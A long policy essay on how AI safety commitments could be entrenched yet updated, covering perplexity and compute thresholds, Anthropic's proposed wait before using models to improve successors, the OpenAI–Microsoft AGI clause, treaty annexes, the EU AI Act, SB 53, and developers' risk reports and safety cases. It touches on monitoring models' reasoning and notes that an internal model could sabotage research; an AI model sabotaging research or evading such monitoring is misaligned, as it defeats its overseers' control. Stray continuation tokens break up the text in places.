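Unlike a training-compute threshold such as 10^25 operations, a perplexity threshold doesn't become outdated when researchers find more efficient ways to pre-train models, because those gains improve the perplexity score. Developers can also estimate perplexity before training. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final score on this kind of test from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A limit on perplexity could therefore stop a training run before it started.

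Perplexity shares the other weakness of compute, because it captures little of what happens after pre-training. Pachocki concedes that it doesn't directly track performance on the tasks people care about, and Under30CEO adds that reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity. A developer that had reached an agreed limit could therefore spend its money on reinforcement learning and stay within the limit, much as American states issued revenue bonds once they had reached their debt limits.

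Scores from different companies are hard to compare because developers divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average. To correct for this, they would have to agree on a common unit, such as the letter. They would also need to use the same test passages, since a company that chose its own could improve its score by choosing predictable text, such as computer code rather than poetry. Someone would have to keep the passages secret, because published ones would leak into training data. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's head of AI doesn't consider the laboratories' scores directly comparable, and that researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score doesn't prove accuracy.

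Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He gave no figure for the first limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he also didn't specify the milestone that would let developers go further, though he mentioned one candidate, a successor to the tools that now monitor a model's written reasoning.

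OpenAI took up the idea in a post of 30 November by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. It calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ", to be used alongside other evaluations, and suggests that before passing the first threshold, developers should have to show that they can still monitor their models. The post gives no number either. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, adds that the post doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would follow a breach.

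OpenAI probably had reasons to leave out the number. Any figure would favour some companies over others, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in where it falls. There is also little evidence about which perplexity level, if any single one, corresponds to a loss of monitorability. OpenAI admits that applying shared standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment". Its proposal would therefore use an exact measurement to decide when developers must stop and a judgement about monitoring to decide when they may continue.

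### A model "significantly more capable" than the last

On the same day as OpenAI's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a proposal that avoids fixed scores. He outlines a law whose fourth principle is a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear power station. He suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen.

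The wait would apply to a frontier model that is significantly more capable, according to Hot Air's summary. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the trigger the same way and adds that the law would cover companies at or near the frontier. Both accounts give a number for the length of the wait, but neither quantifies the capability that would trigger it. Under the fifth principle, which has a separate trigger, an agency would set capability thresholds, each with its own safety and security requirements, and could block the training or use of a model that passed a threshold without meeting its requirements. Hot Air reports that Amodei prefers this to caps on compute.

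A relative trigger stays useful longer than an absolute one. "Significantly more capable" would mean about as much in 2036 as it does now, because each new model resets the standard of comparison, whereas a score from 2026 would be obsolete. But a company could avoid a relative trigger by releasing models in small steps, none of them significantly better than the one before. Five steps of 10% each would compound to a 61% gain without ever starting a wait. Drafters could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that triggered a wait instead of the last one released, though they would still need somebody to decide what counts as significant.

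That decision may be easier if the consequence is modest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the proposal through a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In that model, a 60-day wait delays artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They conclude that Amodei's proposals wouldn't provide the extra year or two that he has said could greatly reduce the risk. This is a fair criticism of the wait as a way to slow AI development. But a short wait should create less of the pressure that Karnofsky described, because a company that loses two months of using its newest model has less reason to fight over the word "significantly" than one that has to stop.

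Anthropic is trying a shorter version on itself. It will wait 14 days before using any frontier-advancing model to improve the capabilities of future models, and may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Safety and security research is exempt. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between capability research and safety research. An outsider could easily count the 14 days but would find it much harder to tell what Anthropic's staff did with the model during them.

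### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

All these measures are substitutes for what people worry about, the effects of AI systems in the world. A threshold can describe such an effect directly, as Anthropic's long-lived clause on weapons does. The best-known threshold of this kind with legal force was financial. It is also a rare example of a capability threshold that the developer could not change alone, because it was part of a contract.

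Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and many billions more later. In return, it received a licence to use OpenAI's technology, but the licence would not cover new systems once OpenAI's board decided that the company had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

The definition dates from 2018 and new technology hasn't made it obsolete, but it has never been precise. The board would have had to decide which work counts as economically valuable, how much of it is "most", and how little supervision makes a system highly autonomous. The board also had an interest in the answer, because declaring AGI would free OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft, its largest investor, which had the opposite interest but no vote.

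In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a financial definition of AGI. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems capable of generating the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Accountants can measure profits, and OpenAI, which was losing billions of dollars a year, could hardly claim to be close to that threshold.

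The $100 billion profit figure was a poor measure of intelligence. A company might earn that much from a popular but unremarkable product, or build an extraordinary system and give it away. Inflation would also lower the threshold slightly every year. The test still required judgement, because it depended on whether a system was *capable* of generating the profits, and the board reportedly kept reasonable discretion to decide that. But the figure did make an early declaration implausible, which was presumably what Microsoft wanted.

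In October 2025, when OpenAI restructured itself as a more conventional company, it and Microsoft changed their agreement again. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Less now depended on the declaration, because Microsoft's rights to models and products would run until 2032 whether or not OpenAI reached AGI. Verification would still have ended OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft, and it could have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods before 2030.

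The panel's role in the payments lasted about six months, and there is no public sign that anyone asked it for a ruling. In April 2026 the companies announced that OpenAI would pay the revenue share until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of its technical progress. Microsoft kept its licence until 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive. The companies had thus replaced a threshold that began as a board's judgement, and later also involved a profit figure and a panel, with fixed dates and a sum of money.

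Requiring both parties' consent entrenched the AGI clause more strongly than anything in a safety framework is entrenched today. OpenAI couldn't have redefined AGI over Microsoft's objection. But the two companies could revise the clause whenever it suited them both, and they did so three times in about three years. Anyone else who cared how OpenAI defined AGI had no say. Two developers who promised each other to observe a safety threshold could likewise release each other from it when both found it burdensome.

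Dates worked for Microsoft and OpenAI because the clause existed to divide money between them, and a date does that as well as a discovery. A safety threshold cannot rely on dates in the same way, because safeguards set to begin or end on a fixed day would do so whether or not the models had become dangerous.

### Easy to check or slow to drift

The measures that are easiest to check tend to lose their connection to the danger fastest. A count of operations or a test score is easy to check because it replaces the danger with something simpler that used to accompany it, and new training methods keep changing how closely the two are related. OpenAI's definition of AGI avoids this problem for the same reason as Anthropic's basic weapons threshold. But no instrument can measure whether a system meets the definition, so someone the other parties trust has to judge each case. Microsoft and OpenAI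 first tried a profit figure, then for a while relied on a panel of outside experts.

The reported profit figure is a partial exception, since it would have drifted slowly and been fairly easy to audit, but only because it measured something other than intelligence. Task length lies between the extremes. It keeps its meaning better than a test score does, but METR has to maintain it.

A drafter can use both kinds of measure, with an easy measurement to determine when a judge must review a model and a description of the danger to define what the judge looks for. Missing a dangerous model is then much worse than flagging a harmless one, because the dangerous model escapes review, while the harmless one only puts its developer through an unnecessary one. The threshold should therefore start well below the level that seems worrying. With efficiency improving threefold a year, setting a compute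 threshold at 10^24 instead of 10^25 gives about two years before it starts to miss the models it was meant to catch.

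## Putting the duty in the main text and the numbers in an annex

Starting with a low compute threshold only delays the need to change it. If the number is in an entrenched text, changing it requires the full amendment procedure. Drafters can avoid this by keeping the duty in the main text and putting the number in a technical annex, which a named body may change by an easier procedure. Oklahoma's drafters did something similar when they let the legislature revise the flash point for lamp oil. Germany put the 0.35% limit in the Basic Law but left the adjustment for the state of the economy to an ordinary statute.

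### Leaving details to ordinary law

Constitution-makers often name a subject and leave its details to a later statute, usually with the words "by law". Ginsburg and Dixon (2011), in *Deciding not to decide*, call this deferral. They checked 981 national constitutions for 120 matters that drafters might defer, and found at least one such clause in 59% of them.

Drafters defer a decision when they can't agree on it, or when they expect any answer to become wrong. Numbers are especially likely to become wrong, and Ginsburg and Dixon found that drafters very often defer them. Examples include legislators' pay, judges' retirement ages and compensation for property the state takes. Many American states instead wrote a retirement age for judges into their constitutions. People often agree that these ages are now too low, but few legislators have wanted to use political capital to amend them.

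A "by law" clause postpones a decision and assigns it to the legislature. A vague clause also postpones a decision, but it may leave people arguing about who should make it. "By law" clauses also work well alongside detail. In Ginsburg and Dixon's data, constitutions with more words per topic contain more of these clauses. Constitutions that are easy to amend contain fewer, presumably because their drafters need them less.

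Constitutions with more deferral also tend to last longer. Each additional "by law" clause is associated with about a 5% lower risk of replacement, so four would lower the risk by about 19% if the relationship held. The relationship may not be causal, since drafters who take care over deferral probably take care over other things too.

A clause's wording determines how much the legislature can do with it. El Salvador's 1883 constitution gave all citizens the vote and left the rules for exercising it to statute. China's 1978 constitution gave the vote to all citizens over 18 but let the legislature make exceptions by law. El Salvador's legislators could organise elections but could not disenfranchise anyone, whereas China's could have excluded whomever they liked. Of the 81 clauses on voting qualifications that Ginsburg and Dixon examined, 64 limited what the legislature could decide.

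### Three treaties with an easier route

Treaties need this technique even more than constitutions do, because an ordinary treaty amendment usually binds only the countries that ratify it. The table compares the easier amendment routes in three treaties, on ozone, shipping safety (the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, or SOLAS) and chemical weapons.

| | Montreal Protocol (1987) | SOLAS (1974) | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) |
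|---|---|---|---|
| What the easier route covers | Limits and deadlines for chemicals already listed | Most of the technical annex | The lists of chemicals, and technical or administrative points in the annexes |
| Who proposes | A party, at least six months before the meeting | A government, at least six months ahead | Any party |
| Who decides | All parties, by consensus or, as a last resort, by two-thirds, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest | Two-thirds of the governments voting in a committee, unless too many governments object afterwards | A 41-member council recommends; its view prevails unless a party objects within 90 days, in which case all parties decide |
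| Time from approval to effect | Six months after formal notice | Usually 18 to 24 months | 180 days after formal notice |
| Can a party opt out? | Only by leaving the treaty | Yes, by objecting in time | Only by leaving the treaty |

#### Adjusting the ozone limits

How hard a treaty provision is to change depends on the procedure that applies to it, not on whether it is in the main text or an annex. Under the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), governments can "adjust" the permitted amount of a listed chemical after expert panels have assessed the evidence. An adjustment binds every party, even one that voted against it. To control an unlisted chemical, governments must amend the protocol. The limits are in the main articles and the lists are in the annexes, so the annexes are harder to change than many of the numbers in the articles.

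The parties have adopted adjustments at seven meetings, in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018, according to UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*. The December 1995 adjustments took effect after eight months, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). The November 2018 adjustments took effect after seven and a half months, according to the Canada Treaty Series' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2023).

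Amendments have been much slower. ECOLEX's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* shows that the 1990 amendment took effect for Canada in August 1992 but for the Central African Republic only in August 2008. The most recent amendment, agreed in Kigali in October 2016, entered into force in January 2019, according to the UK Government's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), and then only for countries that had ratified it.

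The speed was useful as the science became more alarming. In 1987 governments had agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the century. They later used adjustments to ban CFCs completely in developed countries from 1996. Adjustments also made smaller corrections. The *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered a figure in the cap on one group of substitutes from 3.1 to 2.8.

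Governments can't use adjustments to expand their own power to adjust. They had to use the Kigali amendment to gain the power to revise the figures for each chemical's effect on global warming. Changing the majority needed for an adjustment also took an amendment. The original rule required the support of countries that together accounted for at least half of all consumption, which gave the largest users great influence. That amendment, as published by UNEP, instead required separate majorities of developing countries and of other countries.

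#### Counting silence as consent at sea

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, tried both procedures on much the same subject. Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS six times between 1966 and 1973. Each amendment needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and according to IMO's *Conventions*, none received it.

The 1974 version introduced tacit acceptance, so a government that does nothing now counts in favour of a technical amendment instead of against it. The amendment takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the governments object, or the objecting governments' ships make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Governments normally have two years to object, but the committee can shorten this to one.

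This is good evidence that the old procedure was failing for reasons other than opposition. The same organisation was regulating the same industry, and counting silence as acceptance was enough to get amendments through. IMO has no such procedure for its own founding convention. i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* shows that amendments to that convention adopted in 1993 took nine years to enter into force, and it lists amendments adopted in 2021 as still not in force.

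#### Adding a nerve agent to a list

A single opposing vote can block a full amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Changes to its lists of chemicals are easier, since a party that objects can only send the decision to a conference of all parties, which can approve the change by a two-thirds vote if it fails to reach consensus.

In March 2018 a Novichok nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy, Sergei Skripal, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Novichok agents weren't on the convention's lists. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding them in October 2018, and the council supported the proposal in January 2019. An objection then sent the decision to the annual conference, which approved the proposal that November along with a Russian one. The new entries took effect in June 2020, twenty months after the first proposal.

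The delay did less harm than it might have, because using Novichok as a weapon was illegal all along. The main text prohibits any toxic chemical that somebody intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it is on a list. The lists determine which chemicals governments must declare and open to inspection. A drafter who writes the duty this broadly can tolerate an annex that is sometimes out of date.

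### The updating powers in AI law

The European Union's AI Act fixes the duties but lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change the threshold of 10^25 operations that triggers them. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which it adopts itself under a power granted by statute.

The European Commission must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. An objection from either blocks the measure, and either can also revoke the power. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal.

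The Commission appears not to have used this power by late 2026. It must keep the threshold in line with the "state of the art", which could justify lowering or raising it.

Even if the threshold is outdated, the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk after considering factors such as its benchmark results and number of users. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such a model. This power is similar to the general ban in the Chemical Weapons Convention, except that a developer below the threshold has no extra duties until the Commission acts.

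The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives finer detail. The Act requires developers to assess systemic risks, and the Code describes how, including by writing a safety framework. The Code can change without new legislation. But signing is voluntary, and developers that refuse, as Meta did, must show another way that they comply with the Act. A company that disliked a stricter version could therefore withdraw its signature, much as a government can object to a SOLAS amendment. The Commission can impose common rules if it finds a code inadequate.

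California's frontier AI law, SB 53, leaves more to the legislature. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. The state's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that a definition will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it.

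The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, but it cannot change a definition itself. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency update the bill's compute thresholds by regulation, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 requires the department to review the numbers regularly, but the old numbers remain if the legislature ignores its advice.

Neither law has yet shown how well an updating power works for AI.

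### How an annex can undermine the main text

Governments can use an easy route to weaken a rule as well as to strengthen it. Under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries were supposed to stop using the pesticide methyl bromide in 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical. For that year the parties let the United States use more than a third of the amount it had used in 1991, although the limit in the protocol was still zero. The exemptions shrank over the following decade, so they delayed the phase-out rather than preventing it, but the parties needed only an ordinary decision to grant them.

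People also disagree about what counts as a detail. EU legislators may delegate only the "non-essential elements" of a law. In 2010 the Council used a simplified procedure to add rules for patrols at the EU's sea borders, including what border guards could do with people they intercepted and where they should take people they rescued. The Parliament sued, and in 2012 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the rules because they involved political choices that belonged in legislation. The line between essential and non-essential elements was uncertain, so it mattered that a court could decide where it lay.

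The same problem could arise with a compute threshold. Raising it from 10^25 to 10^28 operations would change one digit and exempt nearly every model in use. Anthropic's 2025 exemption for sophisticated insiders weakened the security standard, though it also looked like a technical detail.

The body in charge of the annex may share the interests of those it regulates. In 1946 whaling countries signed a convention with a schedule of catch limits that their commission could change by a three-quarters vote. Changes had to be "based on scientific findings". But most of the commission's members at the time hunted whales, and for years it set Antarctic limits far too high for the whales to recover, even as its scientific advisers called for cuts.

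By 1982 many non-whaling countries had joined, and the commission used the same power to set all commercial catch limits at zero. Norway objected, as the convention allowed, and still hunts whales. Whichever group had the votes controlled the schedule, and the opt-out let some of the countries that mattered most avoid its limits.

Sometimes the body in charge does nothing. Ginsburg and Dixon cite an estimate that Brazil's 1988 constitution needed 314 new laws and 56 complementary acts to take full effect. The divided Congress left many of these matters unsettled, or left them to the president and the courts. Iraq's constitution deferred much of the scheme for sharing oil revenue, and parliament had not passed a national oil law when Ginsburg and Dixon wrote.

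Australia's founders guarded against this by writing temporary rules for federal elections that applied until parliament replaced them. Parliament took seventeen years to replace some of them, but the delay caused no practical trouble. A default can make inaction harmless if the default itself is safe.

### Remedies, and how they have worked

#### Criteria and published reasons

Setting criteria for when the body in charge may change the annex helps only if somebody can enforce them. The whaling commission had a scientific criterion but no court to apply it. The Montreal Protocol also relies on scientific assessments and has worked much better, partly because chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes for CFCs. Whalers had no such alternative. AI developers are probably more like the whalers when a safety rule would delay their most profitable product.

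Published reasons are similarly limited when outsiders can't reject a weak argument. This is true of Anthropic's changelog and of SB 53, which now requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to their frameworks. The Commission's reasons for a new compute threshold would matter more, because the Parliament could read them and block the change.

#### An independent body

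A body independent of the company can refuse a change, but independence isn't enough if the body lacks information. METR needed an unredacted Risk Report and internal data to question Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration. A body that controls an annex would need at least that much access, as well as funding that the company couldn't withhold after an unwelcome decision.

Another safeguard is to delay when a change takes effect. Ginsburg and Dixon found that 100 constitutions leave legislators' pay to ordinary law, which lets legislators set their own salaries. In the United States, the Twenty-seventh Amendment delays any change in congressional pay until after the next election of representatives, so members who vote for a rise have to face the voters before they receive it.

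A safety framework could copy this by applying a looser standard only to models whose training starts after the change. Anthropic would then have had to protect Claude Opus 4 under the security standard that existed before May 2025, or postpone its release. It could still have argued for the exemption, but the exemption wouldn't have covered Claude Opus 4.

#### An easier path for tightening

Drafters can also make limits harder to loosen than to tighten. The Montreal Protocol does this to a small extent, since any country may adopt stricter limits on its own but needs the other parties' agreement to relax the common ones.

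American law on household appliances goes further by letting the Department of Energy raise minimum efficiency standards but not lower them. In January 2001 the department raised the standard for central air conditioners by 30%. The next administration tried to cut the increase to 20%. A federal appeals court ruled in 2004 that the department could not weaken the standard it had adopted, and the 30% increase took effect two years later.

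The rule worked because anyone could see which number was lower, and because states and environmental groups could sue. It was less effective when the department changed the categories. In 2020 the department created a separate class for dishwashers that finish a normal cycle within an hour, and the existing limits on energy and water didn't apply to it. A later administration reversed this, which led to more litigation. A one-way rule for AI would have to cover definitions and exemptions as well as numbers.

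AI tests make the direction of a change harder to judge. Let *O* be the set of models that the old test flags as dangerous and *N* the set that the new test flags. The change is clearly a tightening only if the new test flags everything that the old one did:

*O* ⊆ *N*

A new test will often fail this condition, because it catches some models that the old one missed and misses others that the old one caught. The company can still start using it immediately if it keeps the old test and acts whenever either test flags a model, since *O* is always part of *O* ∪ *N*. Retiring the old test would then loosen the rule, so that step needs the slower approval. Reviewers could compare the two tests only on existing models, so they might misjudge how the tests will treat future ones.

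This arrangement has drawbacks. Some necessary repairs loosen the rules, such as dropping a test that flags every model. Until the slower procedure is complete, the company has to apply expensive safeguards to harmless models. Managers may also hesitate to adopt a stricter rule if they know it will be hard to reverse. A one-year trial period would help, after which the stricter rule would lapse unless the body in charge confirmed it. Only new restrictions should lapse this way, because otherwise the company could remove an established safeguard by waiting.

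### An illustration for one AI commitment

Anthropic's non-binding web descriptions of its ASL-3 safeguards were already a kind of annex, though the company could change them on its own. The illustrative sketch below makes the annex binding and limits who may loosen it. Neither Anthropic nor any other developer has proposed it.

The main text would contain a promise like this: "We will not release a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to cause mass deaths with biological weapons, unless our safeguards keep that risk low. If we cannot show that a model lacks this ability, we will treat it as having it." The main text would also bar anyone from using the annex to narrow the promise, and would require the same steps to change the annex procedure as to change the promise.

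| Annex entry | Who may tighten it | What it takes to loosen it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for the ability | The safety officer, immediately | A published outside review, 90 days' notice and the consent of an independent body | Each test expires after a year, and new models then count as having the ability |
| Minimum strength of filters | The safety officer, immediately | The same | The current minimum continues |
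| Attackers that security must withstand | The safety officer, immediately | The same, and only for models not yet in training | The current list continues |

Suppose researchers find a better test in March. The officer adds it that day, and the company runs it alongside the old one. If the old test flags a model that the new one clears, the company applies the safeguards while outside reviewers examine the disagreement. If they conclude that the old test is obsolete, the independent body can agree to retire it.

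Under this sketch, someone would still have to judge what "significantly help" means and whether the remaining risk is low. If reviewers were slow, an expired test could also hold up a harmless model, so the independent body would need its own deadlines and enough staff to meet them.

#### Who could hold the power in a company

The safety officer and technical staff know the most about the tests and can act fastest, so they are well placed to tighten the annex. But they work for the chief executive, who has an interest in releasing models. A board has more authority, but it also has to consider the company's revenue. OpenAI has a safety and security committee that can delay a release, and such a committee could approve changes that loosen the annex. Its independence would depend on who appoints its members and whether they also answer to investors.

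Anthropic's financially independent Long-Term Benefit Trust is a more promising candidate, and a right to refuse any loosening would extend its existing role in approving outside reviewers. The trustees would need their own technical advisers. Their position isn't completely secure either, because Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trustees' powers without their consent.

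An outside evaluator such as METR would bring more expertise, but it depends on the company for access to models. A contract could guarantee that access and require the evaluator's consent to any loosening. But the parties to a contract can agree to rewrite it, as OpenAI and Microsoft did with their AGI clause. Requiring consent from both the trustees and the evaluator would make that harder, since the company would have to persuade people with technical knowledge as well as people with formal power over its board.

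## General duties and procedures as the part to entrench

Once the tests and numbers are in an annex, the main text consists mostly of a general duty and some procedures. There is some case for entrenching only these parts, because thresholds and tests have changed so quickly and the AI commitments that a developer already can't change alone contain little else. But Anthropic has revised its procedures at least as often as its thresholds since February 2026, and a company can follow a procedure on schedule without making anyone safer.

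### Commitments that a developer can't change alone

State attorneys general oversee charities and can sue to protect charitable assets. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so in 2025 it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to challenge its plan to become a more conventional company. That October, both agreed not to object in return for written commitments about OpenAI's governance.

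The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes the company's directors. On safety and security decisions, those directors have to consider only OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require further safeguards or stop a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but can't be a director. OpenAI has to notify the attorneys general of significant changes to its governance.

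These commitments don't specify capability thresholds or tests. If one of OpenAI's thresholds goes out of date, the committee can override it, so nobody has to amend the agreements when the technology changes. But the committee can also do nothing. When the agreements took effect, every director of the Foundation except the committee's chair also sat on the company's board, so the people who had to disregard profits on safety questions were responsible for profits on other questions. An attorney general could accuse them of breaching the duty, but it would be hard to prove what a director had in mind.

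The attorneys general are still a better counterparty than Microsoft was for the AGI clause, because they gain nothing from relaxing the commitments. They could agree to do so, but they are elected officials and would have to defend that decision in public.

#### California's duty to publish a framework and follow it

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some of a developer's own promises into legal duties. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer sets capability thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models and handles risks from models that only its staff use. The developer decides what to promise on each topic. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

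Under this design, the legislature never has to choose a test, so the duty should not become outdated quickly. But the design also gives a developer a reason to promise less, because an ambitious promise becomes a legal risk. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its obligations under SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. OpenAI says it will update this document as its processes and the law change. It kept the practices that go beyond legal requirements in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, as GovAI notes. The duty to comply presumably covers these legal documents, but it is less clear whether it covers the voluntary ones.

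An early dispute showed that compliance can depend on wording the developer chose. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as being at its High level for cybersecurity, and the group argued that the Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own. OpenAI denied the violation, saying the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, but it acknowledged that its wording was ambiguous. Unlike the disputes over Anthropic's policy, this one could in principle go to court.

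#### The White House accord

In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord that covers similar subjects. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, but Trump described it as "morally binding".

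The accord may have had some effect anyway. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, which it presented as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that claim plausible but points out that on 12 September Altman had made a stronger pledge, to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI didn't mention that pledge. A company that has made two voluntary promises on the same subject can choose which one to measure itself against.

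The attorneys general's agreements, SB 53 and the accord are all mostly procedural, but some are much more binding than others. General wording makes a commitment easier to keep in force for a long time, but the commitment is binding only if somebody outside the company has the power to enforce it.

OpenAI's 30 November proposal for limits on AI also combines a fixed duty with adjustable details. According to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026), developers would have to demonstrate their safeguards first, but the limits could change as safeguards improve and human capabilities grow.

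### Anthropic's reports, goals and reviewers

Risk Reports are the main procedure in Anthropic's current policy. A Risk Report covers every publicly available model, and models used only inside the company if Anthropic determines that they could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. For each danger, Anthropic sets out its evidence about the models, describes the safeguards and estimates the remaining risk. It must also report noteworthy cases where its practice differed from what the previous report described.

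If Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly more of these risks than any model it has analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, even if its next report is due later. This matters because a model can do harm before its release, for instance by sabotaging research inside the company.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for improving security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says it will openly grade its progress toward them, but calls them "not hard commitments." It may change a goal, though it will "strive to avoid" lowering one simply because it couldn't achieve it. The company hopes the embarrassment of missing a published goal will raise the priority of safety work when it competes with commercial work.

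Karnofsky's account of the old policy helps explain this choice. Preparing for ASL-3 created urgency across the company because staff could see what they had to build. The urgency disappeared with ASL-4, whose goals were so distant and abstract that staff could only try long shots or improve security bit by bit. A modest goal with a date may therefore produce more work than an absolute standard nobody knows how to meet, although it gives outsiders less to rely on.

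#### Who reviews the reports

Anthropic plans to make outside review of its Risk Reports normal practice, but it describes this as an experiment and requires a review in only two cases. One is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. The other is when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met this threshold, so the second case now appears to depend only on what the public version omits.

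Anthropic requires reviewers to have expertise in dangerous capabilities, including how tests can mislead. Neither the reviewers nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers can't have family or romantic ties to anyone who works there. Their income and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. They comment on the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, and can publish whatever they conclude, apart from confidential details.

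The Trust's approval of the reviewers matters because a company that pays for a review could otherwise look for a friendly reviewer. The yearly outside check on procedures does not require the Trust to approve the auditor. An auditor could also confirm that Anthropic published every report on time without checking whether the reports were correct.

### OpenAI's safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. Companies in safety-critical industries developed the method long before AI developers adopted it, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Britain began to require a safety case for every offshore installation after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator writes it, and the regulator has to accept it before the installation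 can operate.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI ability brings complexity that makes a safety argument harder to establish than in aviation or nuclear power.

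The guidelines leave the content of the argument fairly open but describe the procedure in detail, as Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

- Someone other than the author writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it.
- Senior leaders then review the case. They include a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run.
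- Auditors and internal oversight bodies get enough access to check the argument.
- If nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
- If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI starts a plan for pausing every affected run.

The individual vetoes now let a single reviewer stop a run. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, by contrast, an internal advisory group recommended safeguards and the company's leadership could reject its advice. But all the reviewers still work for the same chief executive, and the vetoes offer little protection if using one ends a reviewer's career. The automatic pause is less vulnerable to this problem because it takes effect without anyone having to act.

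The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside and outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced. It said that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to release, and that these requirements slow its releases. The wording on oversight is looser, since OpenAI says only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group.

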